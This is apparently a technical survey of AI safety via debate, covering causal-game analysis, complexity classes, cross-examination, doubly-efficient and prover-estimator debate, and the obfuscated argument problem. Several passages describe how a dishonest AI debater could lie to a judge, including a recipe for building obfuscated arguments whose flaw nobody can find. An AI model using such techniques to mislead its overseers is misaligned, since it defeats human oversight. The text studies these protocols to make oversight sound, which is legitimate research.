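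Backward induction solves such a game, starting from the last decision. If the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, then in the last round of the table Bob gets −1 for disputing 14 and 1 for disputing 15, so he disputes 15. One step earlier, Alice has to split a count of 1 between 14 and 15. Bob will dispute whichever number she assigns it to, so a count of 1 for this range is worth −1 to her, while a count of 0 would have been worth 1. Before that, Bob disputes her count for 14–15, which would lose her the debate, rather than her count for 12–13, which is true and would win it. Continuing back through the rounds, a true count is always worth 1 to Alice and a false count −1. She therefore opens with 6 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the table shows what would follow if she didn't.

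Her incentives follow from the same calculation, although nobody has published this step. The graph admits an incentive to steer Bob, as in any debate where he replies to her. But if we fix her opening count at 7 and Bob's policy at the optimal one, every split loses, so she has no control incentive on the verdict. If her opening count is 6 instead, a false split would turn a win into a loss, so she has a control incentive to split truthfully. Both conclusions depend on the judge's ability to test a number and Bob's ability to count.

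Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, introduced the diagrams that causal games build on and a more general way to solve a game in pieces. They call decision A strategically relevant to decision B if whoever makes B needs to consider the policy used at A. The arrows between decision-rule nodes in a causal game show this relation.

Removing a single link can weaken the guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob make their last moves at the same time, so Bob must dispute 14 or 15 before he sees where Alice puts her extra prime. She can toss a coin to decide where to put it, and he can only guess. Her false claim of 7 now wins half the time instead of never. She would still do better by claiming 6, which always wins, but the soundness bound has risen from 0 to 1/2. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements as one way to remove any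 advantage of speaking first or last, but warn that the game may be noisier or harder to learn.

### What the debaters can see

Daphne Koller had already worked on the connection between information and complexity in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995). In that paper, two players with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers before a polynomial-time referee. They send all their moves to the referee, who decides how much of each move to pass on. In causal-game terms, the referee chooses the information links.

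The table gives the results reported in Feigenbaum's 1998 survey. Alice is the player who argues for "yes". The middle column, which translates the results into links, is an inference because the classification is older than the diagrams.

| What the players know | Links into a player's decision | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Both have perfect information | everything either player has done or seen | PSPACE |
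| Both have imperfect information but perfect recall | everything the player has done or seen, but not all of the opponent's moves | EXP |
| Alice has imperfect recall, Bob does not | some of Alice's own past is missing | NEXP |
| Bob has imperfect recall, Alice does not | some of Bob's own past is missing | coNEXP |

EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. In NEXP, a "yes" answer has a witness that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, while in coNEXP the same is true of a "no" answer. All three classes contain PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe they are larger.

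These results have an exact and an approximate version. In the exact version, Alice must be able to win with probability at least 1/2 if the answer is "yes", and Bob must be able to keep her below 1/2 if it is "no". The approximate version replaces these thresholds with 2/3 and 1/3, which is closer to the definitions used for debate. The classes PSPACE, NEXP and coNEXP are the same in both versions. For players with perfect recall, the 1995 paper proved the EXP result only in the exact version. Feige and Kilian later showed that, in the approximate version, the class is PSPACE for games with one round and EXP for games with polynomially many.

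Being able to hide information helps a referee, even though hiding one split from Bob made the prime debate worse. The classes describe the best a referee could do with a suitable set of rules, and a referee who is allowed to hide moves can also reveal them all. The prime debate was designed for players who see everything, so hiding a split from Bob without changing the other rules only handicaps him.

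Forgetting helps the referee because a player who remembers their earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them. A player who has forgotten them has to answer from a plan made in advance, so the referee can ask about small parts of a plan that would be far too long to write out. If Alice is the forgetful player, her plan can serve as an exponentially long witness for "yes", which explains the link with NEXP. Bob's plan can likewise be a witness for "no" if he is the one who forgets.

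PSPACE is unusually robust by comparison. Feigenbaum reports that the class stays the same if random coin tosses replace Bob, even when the referee must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. This is the single-prover theorem in another form, so it does not show that Bob is unnecessary when the judge relies on human judgement. In 1998 she knew of no class that matched games of imperfect information as consistently.

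### Cross-examination and forgetful debaters

An AI system can be copied as it was at an earlier point in a debate, whereas a person cannot forget on command. Cross-examination lets a debater question such copies of the opponent. Each copy has access to what had happened by that point, but not to the other copies' questions or answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces cross-examination to 2020 work by Barnes and Christiano.

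One use of cross-examination is to pin down vague language. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which counts the number 5 twice. If Bob disputes the second count, she can say that the range includes 5. If he objects to how she divided the numbers, she can say that it excludes 5. To prevent this, Bob first asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, then attacks whichever part of her argument the answer makes false. If she later contradicts that answer, he can show it to the judge.

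Cross-examination also lets unlimited debaters settle a larger class of problems. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, an update to the 2020 comparison of training proposals, lists PSPACE for ordinary debate and NEXP for debate with cross-examination. These are lower bounds, so either form of debate might handle a larger class than the one listed.

A typical NEXP problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies every clause. The formula has, say, 2¹⁰⁰ variables and is too long to write down, but a small circuit describes it by producing any clause on request. Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists. She cannot recite it, but Bob can ask separate copies of her for the values of different variables. Since the copies cannot coordinate during the debate, consistent answers amount to a fixed table of values. If no assignment satisfies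 the formula, any such table violates at least one clause, and Bob can find that clause and show the judge the circuit's description of it and Alice's values for its few variables. If her answers vary, he can repeat a question until two answers conflict. If a satisfying assignment exists, an honest Alice answers from it and Bob finds no error.

Feigenbaum and colleagues found the same class for a forgetful Alice, for similar reasons but under different rules. In a causal game, each copy would have its own decision node, with links from the question it receives and the transcript up to the point of copying, but none from the other copies' answers.

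Missing memories can also remove equilibria. Fox and colleagues give an example based on matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In their version, one player must submit a choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but has forgotten it by then. That player forfeits if the two choices differ. Randomising separately on each occasion will sometimes cause a forfeit, and always showing the same side is easy to beat, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, which randomise independently at each decision.

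An equilibrium exists if the forgetful player can use a mixed policy, meaning it picks a complete plan at random at the start and follows it throughout. In this game, the forgetful player can guarantee winning half the time if one coin toss settles both choices, but only a quarter of the time if it tosses separately for each. Fox and colleagues point out that every influence diagram has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies, and they prove that deciding whether one exists in behavioural policies is at least as hard as any problem in NEXP.

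If a cross-examined Alice wants to be unpredictable to Bob, her copies have the same difficulty, since they must agree with one another without communicating. The rules of a debate would therefore need to specify whether copies share a source of randomness. In the diagram, a shared source is an extra node with an arrow to each copy's decision. An honest Alice who answers from a satisfying assignment doesn't need a shared source, because she can use the same assignment every time.

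A copy may also not know how many questions have come before, which Fox and colleagues call absent-mindedness. In their example, a driver cannot tell the first motorway exit from the second. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for neither. A driver with a fixed plan does the same thing at both exits and so gets at most 1, but one who leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit gets 4/3 on average. An absent-minded debater might likewise do better by answering at random than by following any fixed plan.

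Irving and colleagues consider the opposite change, in which each debater can see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. This access would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. It adds nothing for debaters with unlimited computing power, since each can already work out everything it needs from the transcript.

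### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read far more than a person could. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how few bits a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They count bits of both the question and the debate, and call the minimum the debate query complexity.

In the prime debate, the judge can read less if Alice writes more. Instead of splitting her count, Alice could write a running total beside each number from 0 to 15. For the total to end at 7, it has to go wrong somewhere, for instance by rising from 6 to 7 at 15. Bob points to that line, which takes 4 bits. The judge reads those 4 bits and the 3-bit totals before and after the line, which makes 10 bits however many Alice wrote, and then tests whether 15 is prime.

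For 64-bit numbers, the list would have about 10¹⁹ lines. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by first holding an ordinary debate and then applying the same trick to the judge's calculation, which is only polynomially long. They describe the calculation as a circuit of m gates, each computing one bit from two others. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either points to a gate whose output is wrong or accepts them all. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more bits, which are that gate's output and its two inputs. Since m is polynomial in the length of the question, n, the number of bits the judge reads grows only as the logarithm of n. They call this method cross-examination too, although Alice has written everything down and Bob does not question any copies.

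Debates with O(log n) queries can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the judge may use a polynomial-length advice string that depends on the question's length but not its content. The suffix is needed because the definition allows a different judge for each length, without requiring a single algorithm that produces all of them.

The proof in the other direction starts from a judge who reads at most a·log₂ n bits. Each bit can determine which one the judge reads next, so across all possible debates the judge can read fewer than nᵃ distinct positions. A table of polynomial size can then describe everything the judge does, and it serves as the advice. The debate could still be very long, because a statement the judge never reads may affect the verdict by changing a later statement. But the honest debater can skip such a round by imagining an arbitrary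 reply and continuing as if the opponent had made it. Removing all the unread rounds leaves a debate of polynomial length.

No judge can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits can take at most 2^ℓ positions into account, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n for a question of n bits, which is about 20 for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 queries are enough at that length, whatever the complexity of the problem, but their theorem allows a constant factor. If the judge's circuit had n² gates, the judge would need to read 43 bits under their method, and Alice would have to write out all 10¹² gate values.

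Random choices by the judge do not help much, since the paper proves that even a judge who may err a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. This is compatible with an older result in Feigenbaum's survey, where a referee who tosses about log n coins needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question, because the older result does not count the bits of the question that the referee reads. It also has the players encode their moves so that reading a few random bits reveals any cheating, which would be hard to do in an argument meant for a person.

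The circuit method requires everyone to know exactly how the judge computes a verdict, because Bob must find a faulty gate and the judge must know what that gate should do. Nobody can write a person's judgement as such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate needs when the judge must also consult human values, or when the debaters have limited computing power.

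## Doubly-efficient debate: an honest side with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem allows protocols in which the honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system could do. It also does not settle whether dishonest debaters gain an advantage when debaters have limited time. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) restrict the honest debater to polynomial time and place no limit on the dishonest one.

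### The definition

The parameters of a doubly-efficient protocol are the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of queries q that the judge makes to the oracle. The honest side must meet the usual completeness and soundness conditions within its time limit, however much the opponent can compute. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the lengths of an oracle query and the question, and q must grow more slowly than the question's length. Ideally q is constant, so that harder problems need no more human labour.

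"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge are efficient. The term comes from earlier work on delegation, in which a weak computer checks a calculation done by a stronger, untrusted one. In the 2024 conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the definition formalizes the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying. They assume that debaters can predict human answers accurately, but not that debaters report those predictions honestly.

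### Why the oracle defeats a single prover

The proof of the single-prover theorem for PSPACE turns logic into algebra. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas match the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they are also defined for other numbers. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the verifier tests each claim at a random number, doing all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so with a prime near 10¹⁸, a false claim passes the test with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁶.

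The verifier cannot carry out this test with an oracle, because it would need the answer to a question in which some of the bits have values such as 17. A person who can judge whether a clause in a contract is acceptable has no answer to such a question.

Other encodings do not solve the problem in general. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied the random oracle model (ROM), in which everyone can query a function with random answers. They proved that no succinct proof system can handle computations that query this function, even if the prover and verifier exchange messages and cheating provers have limited computing power. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the intuition that the verifier has to check every oracle answer if the result depends on all of them being right.

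Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if an expert would accept each one. If Alice alone vouches for the contract and the judge asks the expert about ten clauses at random, the judge misses a single bad clause 99% of the time. If Bob knows which clause is bad, he can point to it, and the judge has to ask about only that one.

### One disputed step

The simplest protocol assumes the expert always gives the same answer to the same question. Let M be a procedure of T steps, such as a set of written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. A transcript of M records the bit M writes at each step, and the last bit is the answer. Alice claims the answer is "yes".

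As in the circuit method, Alice writes out the whole calculation. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong and names the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads those entries and carries out the step, consulting the expert if it requires human judgement. Alice wins if her entry for that step is right and loses otherwise.

The judge checks the step against the entries Alice wrote, without knowing whether they are true. This is enough because a transcript must be correct if every step follows from the entries before it. If the correct answer is "no" and Alice's transcript ends in "yes", at least one step must fail the check, and Bob can find it by running M himself. If her transcript is correct, every step passes. Completeness is therefore 1 and soundness is 0.

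The honest debaters need time of order T log T, only slightly more than running M once. The judge needs time of order ℓ log T, where ℓ is the length of an oracle query, and asks the expert at most one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify the protocol as cross-examination because the judge reads only selected parts of the transcript.

If the judge has to read everything the debaters write, the halving protocol gives the same guarantee. The honest side again needs only about T log T time, so the debaters need unlimited computing power only when the computation is exponentially long. The judge's time in this protocol grows with the memory that M uses.

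Alice may also have to find a solution before she can defend it. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and wants a plan, a justification of the plan, and the result. Alice first proposes the plan and its justification, which serve as a witness, and M is the procedure that checks the justification and carries out the plan. The theorem for this case assumes the honest debaters receive the witness as part of their input, so it limits the computation needed to argue for a good plan but not the computation needed to find one.

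### When human answers vary

People often disagree about fuzzy questions, so the stochastic version of the protocol models human judgement as asking a randomly chosen person. A transcript then has no single correct version, and a dishonest Alice could fill it with whichever answers suited her. The protocol prevents this by making her state the probability of each answer and leaving the choice to chance.

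In the caffeine example, one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When the debaters reach a study, the round goes as follows.

1. Alice states the probability that a random rater would call the study clearly flawed, say 0.75.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
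3. If the result is at most 0.75, the next entry in the transcript is "flawed". Otherwise it is "not flawed". Here it is "flawed", and the study is out.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or aborts it.
5. If he aborts, the judge puts the question to many raters and compares the share who say "flawed" with Alice's 0.75. She loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, where d is a level of precision fixed in advance. Otherwise Bob loses.

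If Bob never aborts, the last entry is the verdict.

An honest debater can make the draw fair without the other's help. If Alice's number is uniformly random, the fractional part of its sum with Bob's number is also uniform, whatever number Bob picks. Bob gains little by aborting after an unlucky draw, because the judge tests only the probability Alice stated.

The tolerances protect whichever side is honest. An honest Alice estimates the probability by simulating many human answers, and her estimate is almost always within 1/(8d) of the truth. The judge's sample is usually within 1/(8d) as well, so the two differ by less than 1/(4d) and she wins. An honest Bob aborts only if Alice's estimate differs from his own by at least 1/(2d). If his estimate is within 1/(8d) of the truth, hers must be off by at least 3/(8d), and the judge's sample will then usually differ from hers by 1/(4d) or more.

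### The Lipschitz condition

Bob has to let small misstatements pass, and over a long computation they could add up to a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how much small changes in the oracle can affect the result. For every question x and every alternative oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

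If no answer's probability moves by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" moves by no more than K points.

The 2024 version contrasts the average of a population's answers with their XOR, which is 1 ("yes") if the number of "yes" answers is odd. One procedure reports the answer of a randomly chosen person, and another reports the XOR. If 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no", neither procedure can report "yes". If each person instead has an independent 0.1% chance of answering "yes", the first procedure's chance of reporting "yes" rises from 0 to 0.1%, so K is 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 43%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider asking for the XOR almost meaningless, because a single person's error can reverse it.

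The contract, whose K is 1,000, has a similar problem, even though it is reasonable to want every clause checked. It is certain to pass if raters are certain to accept each of its 1,000 clauses, but it passes only 37% of the time if each clause has a 0.1% chance of rejection.

For a K-Lipschitz procedure with T steps, the protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The honest debaters need time on the order of K²T log T, and the judge makes on the order of K² oracle queries. Every T-step procedure is K-Lipschitz for some K on the order of T, so the theorem always applies, but it saves human labour only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

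The two fractions come from adding up the possible errors. The theorem assumes that M itself gives the right answer with probability above 2/3. Setting d to 150K, rounded up, keeps the effect of the misstatements that Bob tolerates to K/d, or at most 1/150. If the true answer is "no", Alice wins with probability at most

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The 1/25 allows for a serious misstatement that Bob or the judge's sample fails to catch, and the 1/50 allows for Bob wrongly aborting in any of the T rounds. If the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.634, which exceeds 3/5. Most of the remaining error comes from M.

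### How many people the judge must ask

When Bob aborts over a question of judgement, the judge takes r = 192 d² log 100 samples. For K = 1, d is 150. The proof's error bound works if the logarithm is natural, which gives

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge needs this many because the test has to distinguish 75% from about 75.2%. The number is the same whether the computation has a million steps or a trillion, because the judge tests only one step. The debaters have to be accurate at every step, so the number of human answers they simulate per step grows with T, but only logarithmically. For a million steps, an honest debater simulates about 80 million human answers per step.

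A judge could instead run M once with real people and get the right answer with probability above 2/3. With these constants, a debate that Bob aborts saves human labour only if M needs more than about 20 million human judgements. For the contract, with K = 1,000, the formula gives 20 trillion samples, while running M takes 1,000. These comparisons are not in the paper. They describe the worst case, since the judge asks nobody if Bob never aborts or if he disputes a purely mechanical step.

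The constants in the proof are larger than they need to be. The proof uses a version of the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound of the same kind, would give the judge the same confidence with a sixth as many samples, about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean version has different constants, and in the 2023 paper they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants.

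The documentation for the Lean version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists other differences. The Lean version counts only oracle queries as time. It also requires the Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

Training requires human labour. When the trained system answers a new question, Alice and Bob still debate, but no person takes part. The user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

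### The protocol as a causal game

No published diagram of this protocol exists, but its rules determine one. The table shows a single round.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability | decision | question, earlier rounds |
| Alice's number | decision by a copy of Alice | question |
| Bob's number | decision by a copy of Bob | question |
| Next entry | chance | Alice's probability, both numbers |
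| Continue or abort | decision by Bob | everything above |
| Judge's sample | chance | question, earlier entries |
| Verdict, if the debate ends here | chance | Alice's probability, next entry, Bob's choice, judge's sample |

The copies make the draw fair because there is no information link between the two numbers. If Bob could see Alice's 0.62 before choosing, he could pick 0.81 to make the entry "flawed" or 0.2 to make it "not flawed". He could control every uncertain entry in the transcript this way, and the judge would never catch him because the judge tests only Alice's probability. Without the link, any number he picks gives "flawed" with probability 0.75, provided Alice's number is uniform.

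A path still runs from Bob's number through the entry to his reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on the entry. Bob has no such incentive as long as Alice's number is uniform, but this depends on her policy. The Lean version, posted by Irving (2023) in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, removes the path by making the draw a fixed part of the protocol. One chance node, with an arrow from Alice's probability, replaces the two number decisions and the entry they produced. Whatever their policies, the debaters can influence the draw only through that probability. Bob also accepts or rejects the probability before the draw, so no link runs from the draw to his decision.

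The limit on computing power restricts which policies a debater can use, but the theorem shows that a good one is still available. In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the debate as a zero-sum game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts. In any Nash equilibrium, she therefore gets at least 3/5 if the answer is "yes", since otherwise she could gain by switching to the honest strategy. She gets at most 2/5 if the answer is "no", since otherwise Bob could gain by switching to his honest strategy. These bounds don't imply that the debaters play honestly in equilibrium, because another strategy might earn just as much.

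### The argument has to be written out

The theorems cover computations that a person could check by reading the whole transcript, given enough time. The honest debater has to produce that whole transcript, even if the judge reads very little of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this could be impractical because an AI system may have learned shortcuts from its training data that solve a problem quickly, but in steps that no person can judge.

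A version that people can check should exist if the extended Church–Turing thesis is true, which holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. If it squares the number of steps, ten million steps become 100 trillion.

One remedy is to expand only the part in dispute. A second oracle represents the AI's own shortcuts and can answer everything the human oracle can and more. Alice writes a short version using these shortcuts, and Bob picks a step. She expands that step into steps a person can judge, Bob picks one of those, and the judge checks it. If the short version has 10,000 steps and each expands into another 10,000, Alice writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. The saving disappears if Bob knows that some step is wrong but cannot tell which, because he would have to check every step.

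The protocol also requires debaters to predict human judgement very precisely. For K = 1, an honest Alice must predict the share of raters who would say "flawed" to within 1/1,200, or a twelfth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be attributing too much power to AI systems, and ask whether approximate knowledge of human judgement would be enough.

### One prover for robust computations

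Chen and colleagues question whether debate needs two AI systems. They object that it assumes two models with proper incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. The objection about equal abilities applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the dishonest debater may be far more powerful. Each side needs only enough power to carry out its honest strategy. But the theorems do not show that either debater will be truthful after training.

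Their alternative uses a single prover and avoids the impossibility result by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. When an answer changes, later questions that depend on it change too. Their simplest protocol for robust computations has three stages.

1. Alice runs the computation, records every oracle query and answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. She cannot feasibly alter the record afterwards without the change showing.
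2. She proves that the computation makes the recorded queries and outputs "yes" when it receives the recorded answers. The answers are now ordinary data, so a standard single-prover method works.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the judge misses all the false ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. If at most a fraction ε are false, robustness ensures that the output is still correct. When ε is 1%, the judge asks 200 questions, however long the computation is.

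The table compares the protocols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Judge's oracle queries | What it covers | Cheating side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, fixed answers | 1 | any polynomial-time computation | unlimited |
| Debate, random answers | K² | K-Lipschitz computations | unlimited |
| Single prover, queries independent of earlier answers | 1/ε | ε-robust computations | unlimited |
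| Single prover, queries in m successive stages | m/ε | ε-robust computations | unlimited |
| Single prover with cryptography | 1/ε | ε-robust computations | polynomial time |
| Single prover with cryptography, algebraic oracle | 1 | any polynomial-time computation | polynomial time |

Doing without Bob has several drawbacks. The two protocols that withstand a cheat with unlimited computing power take more of the judge's computing time, which grows with ε times the number of oracle queries in the computation. The cryptographic protocols are faster but rely on unproven assumptions, for instance that nobody can feasibly find two records with the same fingerprint. The last protocol in the table needs an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can represent, because the judge queries that polynomial at a random point. A database can be converted into this form, but a person could not answer such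 a query, which is also why the classical single-prover theorem fails.

Robustness is the greatest restriction. Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural when people make mistakes, and suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust. They leave a formal treatment to future work. The contract example shows a difficulty with this idea, though the calculation is not theirs. Suppose three experts rate each of the 1,000 clauses and the majority decides. If one clause is bad, Alice can make the contract pass by falsifying two of the 3,000 answers. The computation is therefore robust only for ε below 2/3,000, and the judge has to check more than 3,000 entries, so the protocol saves nothing. Asking several people protects against scattered mistakes, but a liar can put all the false answers on one clause. In a debate with fixed answers, Bob would point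 to the bad clause and the judge would ask one question.

A protocol with a single prover still requires a procedure that people can specify. There must be a description of the computation for the verifier to use, even if the verifier is too weak to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI's work on a task that nobody knows how to do.

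## Prover-estimator debate: answering arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate works for an honest debater with limited computing power, but the debater has to write out the whole argument. Recursive debate takes less work because the debaters expand only the part in dispute, as in the halving protocol. However, Bob must know which part to dispute, and a dishonest Alice can choose an argument that hides this from him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this problem with prover-estimator debate, which they published in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to say where he is wrong.

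### A false claim with no visible flaw

Let N be a 617-digit number that somebody made by multiplying two secret primes of similar length. Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both know she is wrong.

Alice divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into ten intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob picks an interval to dispute, Alice divides that interval into ten, and so on. If Bob ever picks an interval without a factor, the rest of the debate is about a true claim and he loses. Picking correctly every time would mean factoring N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he picks at random, he has to guess correctly about 308 times in a row, with a one-in-ten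 chance each time.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem after running into it in debates between people. They do not think the factoring example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could probably explain that a proof of the primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. But they found that a dishonest debater could build a more natural-looking obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

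Their recipe starts with an answer that may or may not be true. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be strong enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues for it, then repeats the procedure. Eventually, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

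A judge has trouble telling such an argument from an honest one. In a long honest argument, every step the judge checks is correct, and in an obfuscated one, almost every step is. In both cases, one debater says a flaw is unlikely and the other says there must be one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a polynomial-time judge using random numbers can check a written proof. Complexity theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

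### The rules

The argument is a tree of depth d in which each claim depends on q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The number ρ ≥ 1 sets how fast the stakes rise.

Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is "yes". A trusted random draw then produces "yes" with that probability, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer. The debate continues in rounds numbered from d down to 1.

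1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A trusted draw picks one combination using Bob's probabilities, and the agreed rule turns it into an answer for the current claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives this answer minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by 1/ρ^k in round k. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
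5. Alice picks a subclaim to debate next, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

After round 1, the current claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. If the claim refers to a piece of evidence, Alice must supply that evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot adapt it to the path the debate took. She then receives the difference between the judge's answer and Bob's probability, again with the sign that matches the direction she named. The stake is now 1. In every round, Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

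Until the judge steps in, Bob's probabilities only have to be consistent with each other. If he gives a claim a probability of 30% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 80%, Alice earns half the stake on average by saying "too low".

In the factoring example, Bob no longer has to find the bad interval. He can say that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each claim of "no factor here" has a probability of 90%. Suppose Alice picks one of these claims and says that 90% is too low. Leaving the stake aside, she gains 0.1 if the interval has no factor and loses 0.9 if it has one. If she cannot locate the factor either, her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

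Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare prover-estimator debate to code review. A reviewer often can't point to a bug in a large change but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. The programmer must then supply enough tests to make the code believable even if the reviewer doubts each test a little.

### Stability

Bob can be equally vague about a true argument. Suppose N is prime and Alice makes the same ten claims, all of them now true. If Bob still says that exactly one is false, his probability for each claim is off by only 0.1, but he is completely wrong about N. An honest Alice can defeat this tactic only if small errors about her subclaims cannot add up to a large error about her main claim.

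Stability makes this precise. Let z* be the true answers to the subclaims and M the rule that combines them. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every set of probabilities Bob might give,

if P[zᵢ ≠ z*ᵢ] ≤ ε for each subclaim i, then P[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρε.

If Bob is off by at most ε on each subclaim, he is off by at most ρε on the main claim. This holds however he correlates his errors, for instance if he says that two subclaims are either both true or both false. The smallest ρ that works equals what complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity.

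Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are, and all three are true. Bob gets the main claim wrong only when a draw from his probabilities makes at least two subclaims false. If each is false with probability at most ε, the expected number of false subclaims is at most 3ε, so at least two are false with probability at most 3ε/2. Bob can reach this limit by making each of the three pairs false with probability ε/2. The decomposition is therefore stable with ρ = 1.5 and no smaller value.

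The table gives the smallest ρ for other arguments. Li and colleagues use 50 supporting papers out of 99 to show how fragile a majority can be, and the other values follow from the definition.

| How the subclaims combine | True subclaims | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 must be true | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Majority of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 | 50 |

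### The error in the first version

The main theorem of the first preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Bob estimated each subclaim's probability given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones, and the definition assumed that each estimate was off by less than ε. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the overall probability of each subclaim regardless of the answers to the others.

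An example worked out from the two definitions shows that Bob's errors can be harder to detect in his conditional probabilities than in his marginal ones. The main claim is again the majority vote of three true subclaims. If every conditional probability is off by at most 10%, at least two subclaims come out false with probability at most 2.8%, so the majority vote seems to shrink Bob's errors. But Bob can say that all three are true with probability 90% and all three are false with probability 10%, which puts him off by 10% on the main claim. The first subclaim then comes out true nine times out of ten, and in those draws his conditional probabilities for the other two are exactly right. His large conditional errors appear only in the remaining draws. His marginal probabilities are off by 10% for all three subclaims in every debate, and Alice can calculate them from the probabilities he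 has given.

The correction changes which arguments count as stable. The first version used ρ = 1/2, so errors had to shrink at every level of the tree. With marginal probabilities, ρ must be at least 1 unless the subclaims have no effect on the main claim, because Bob can always make them wrong together.

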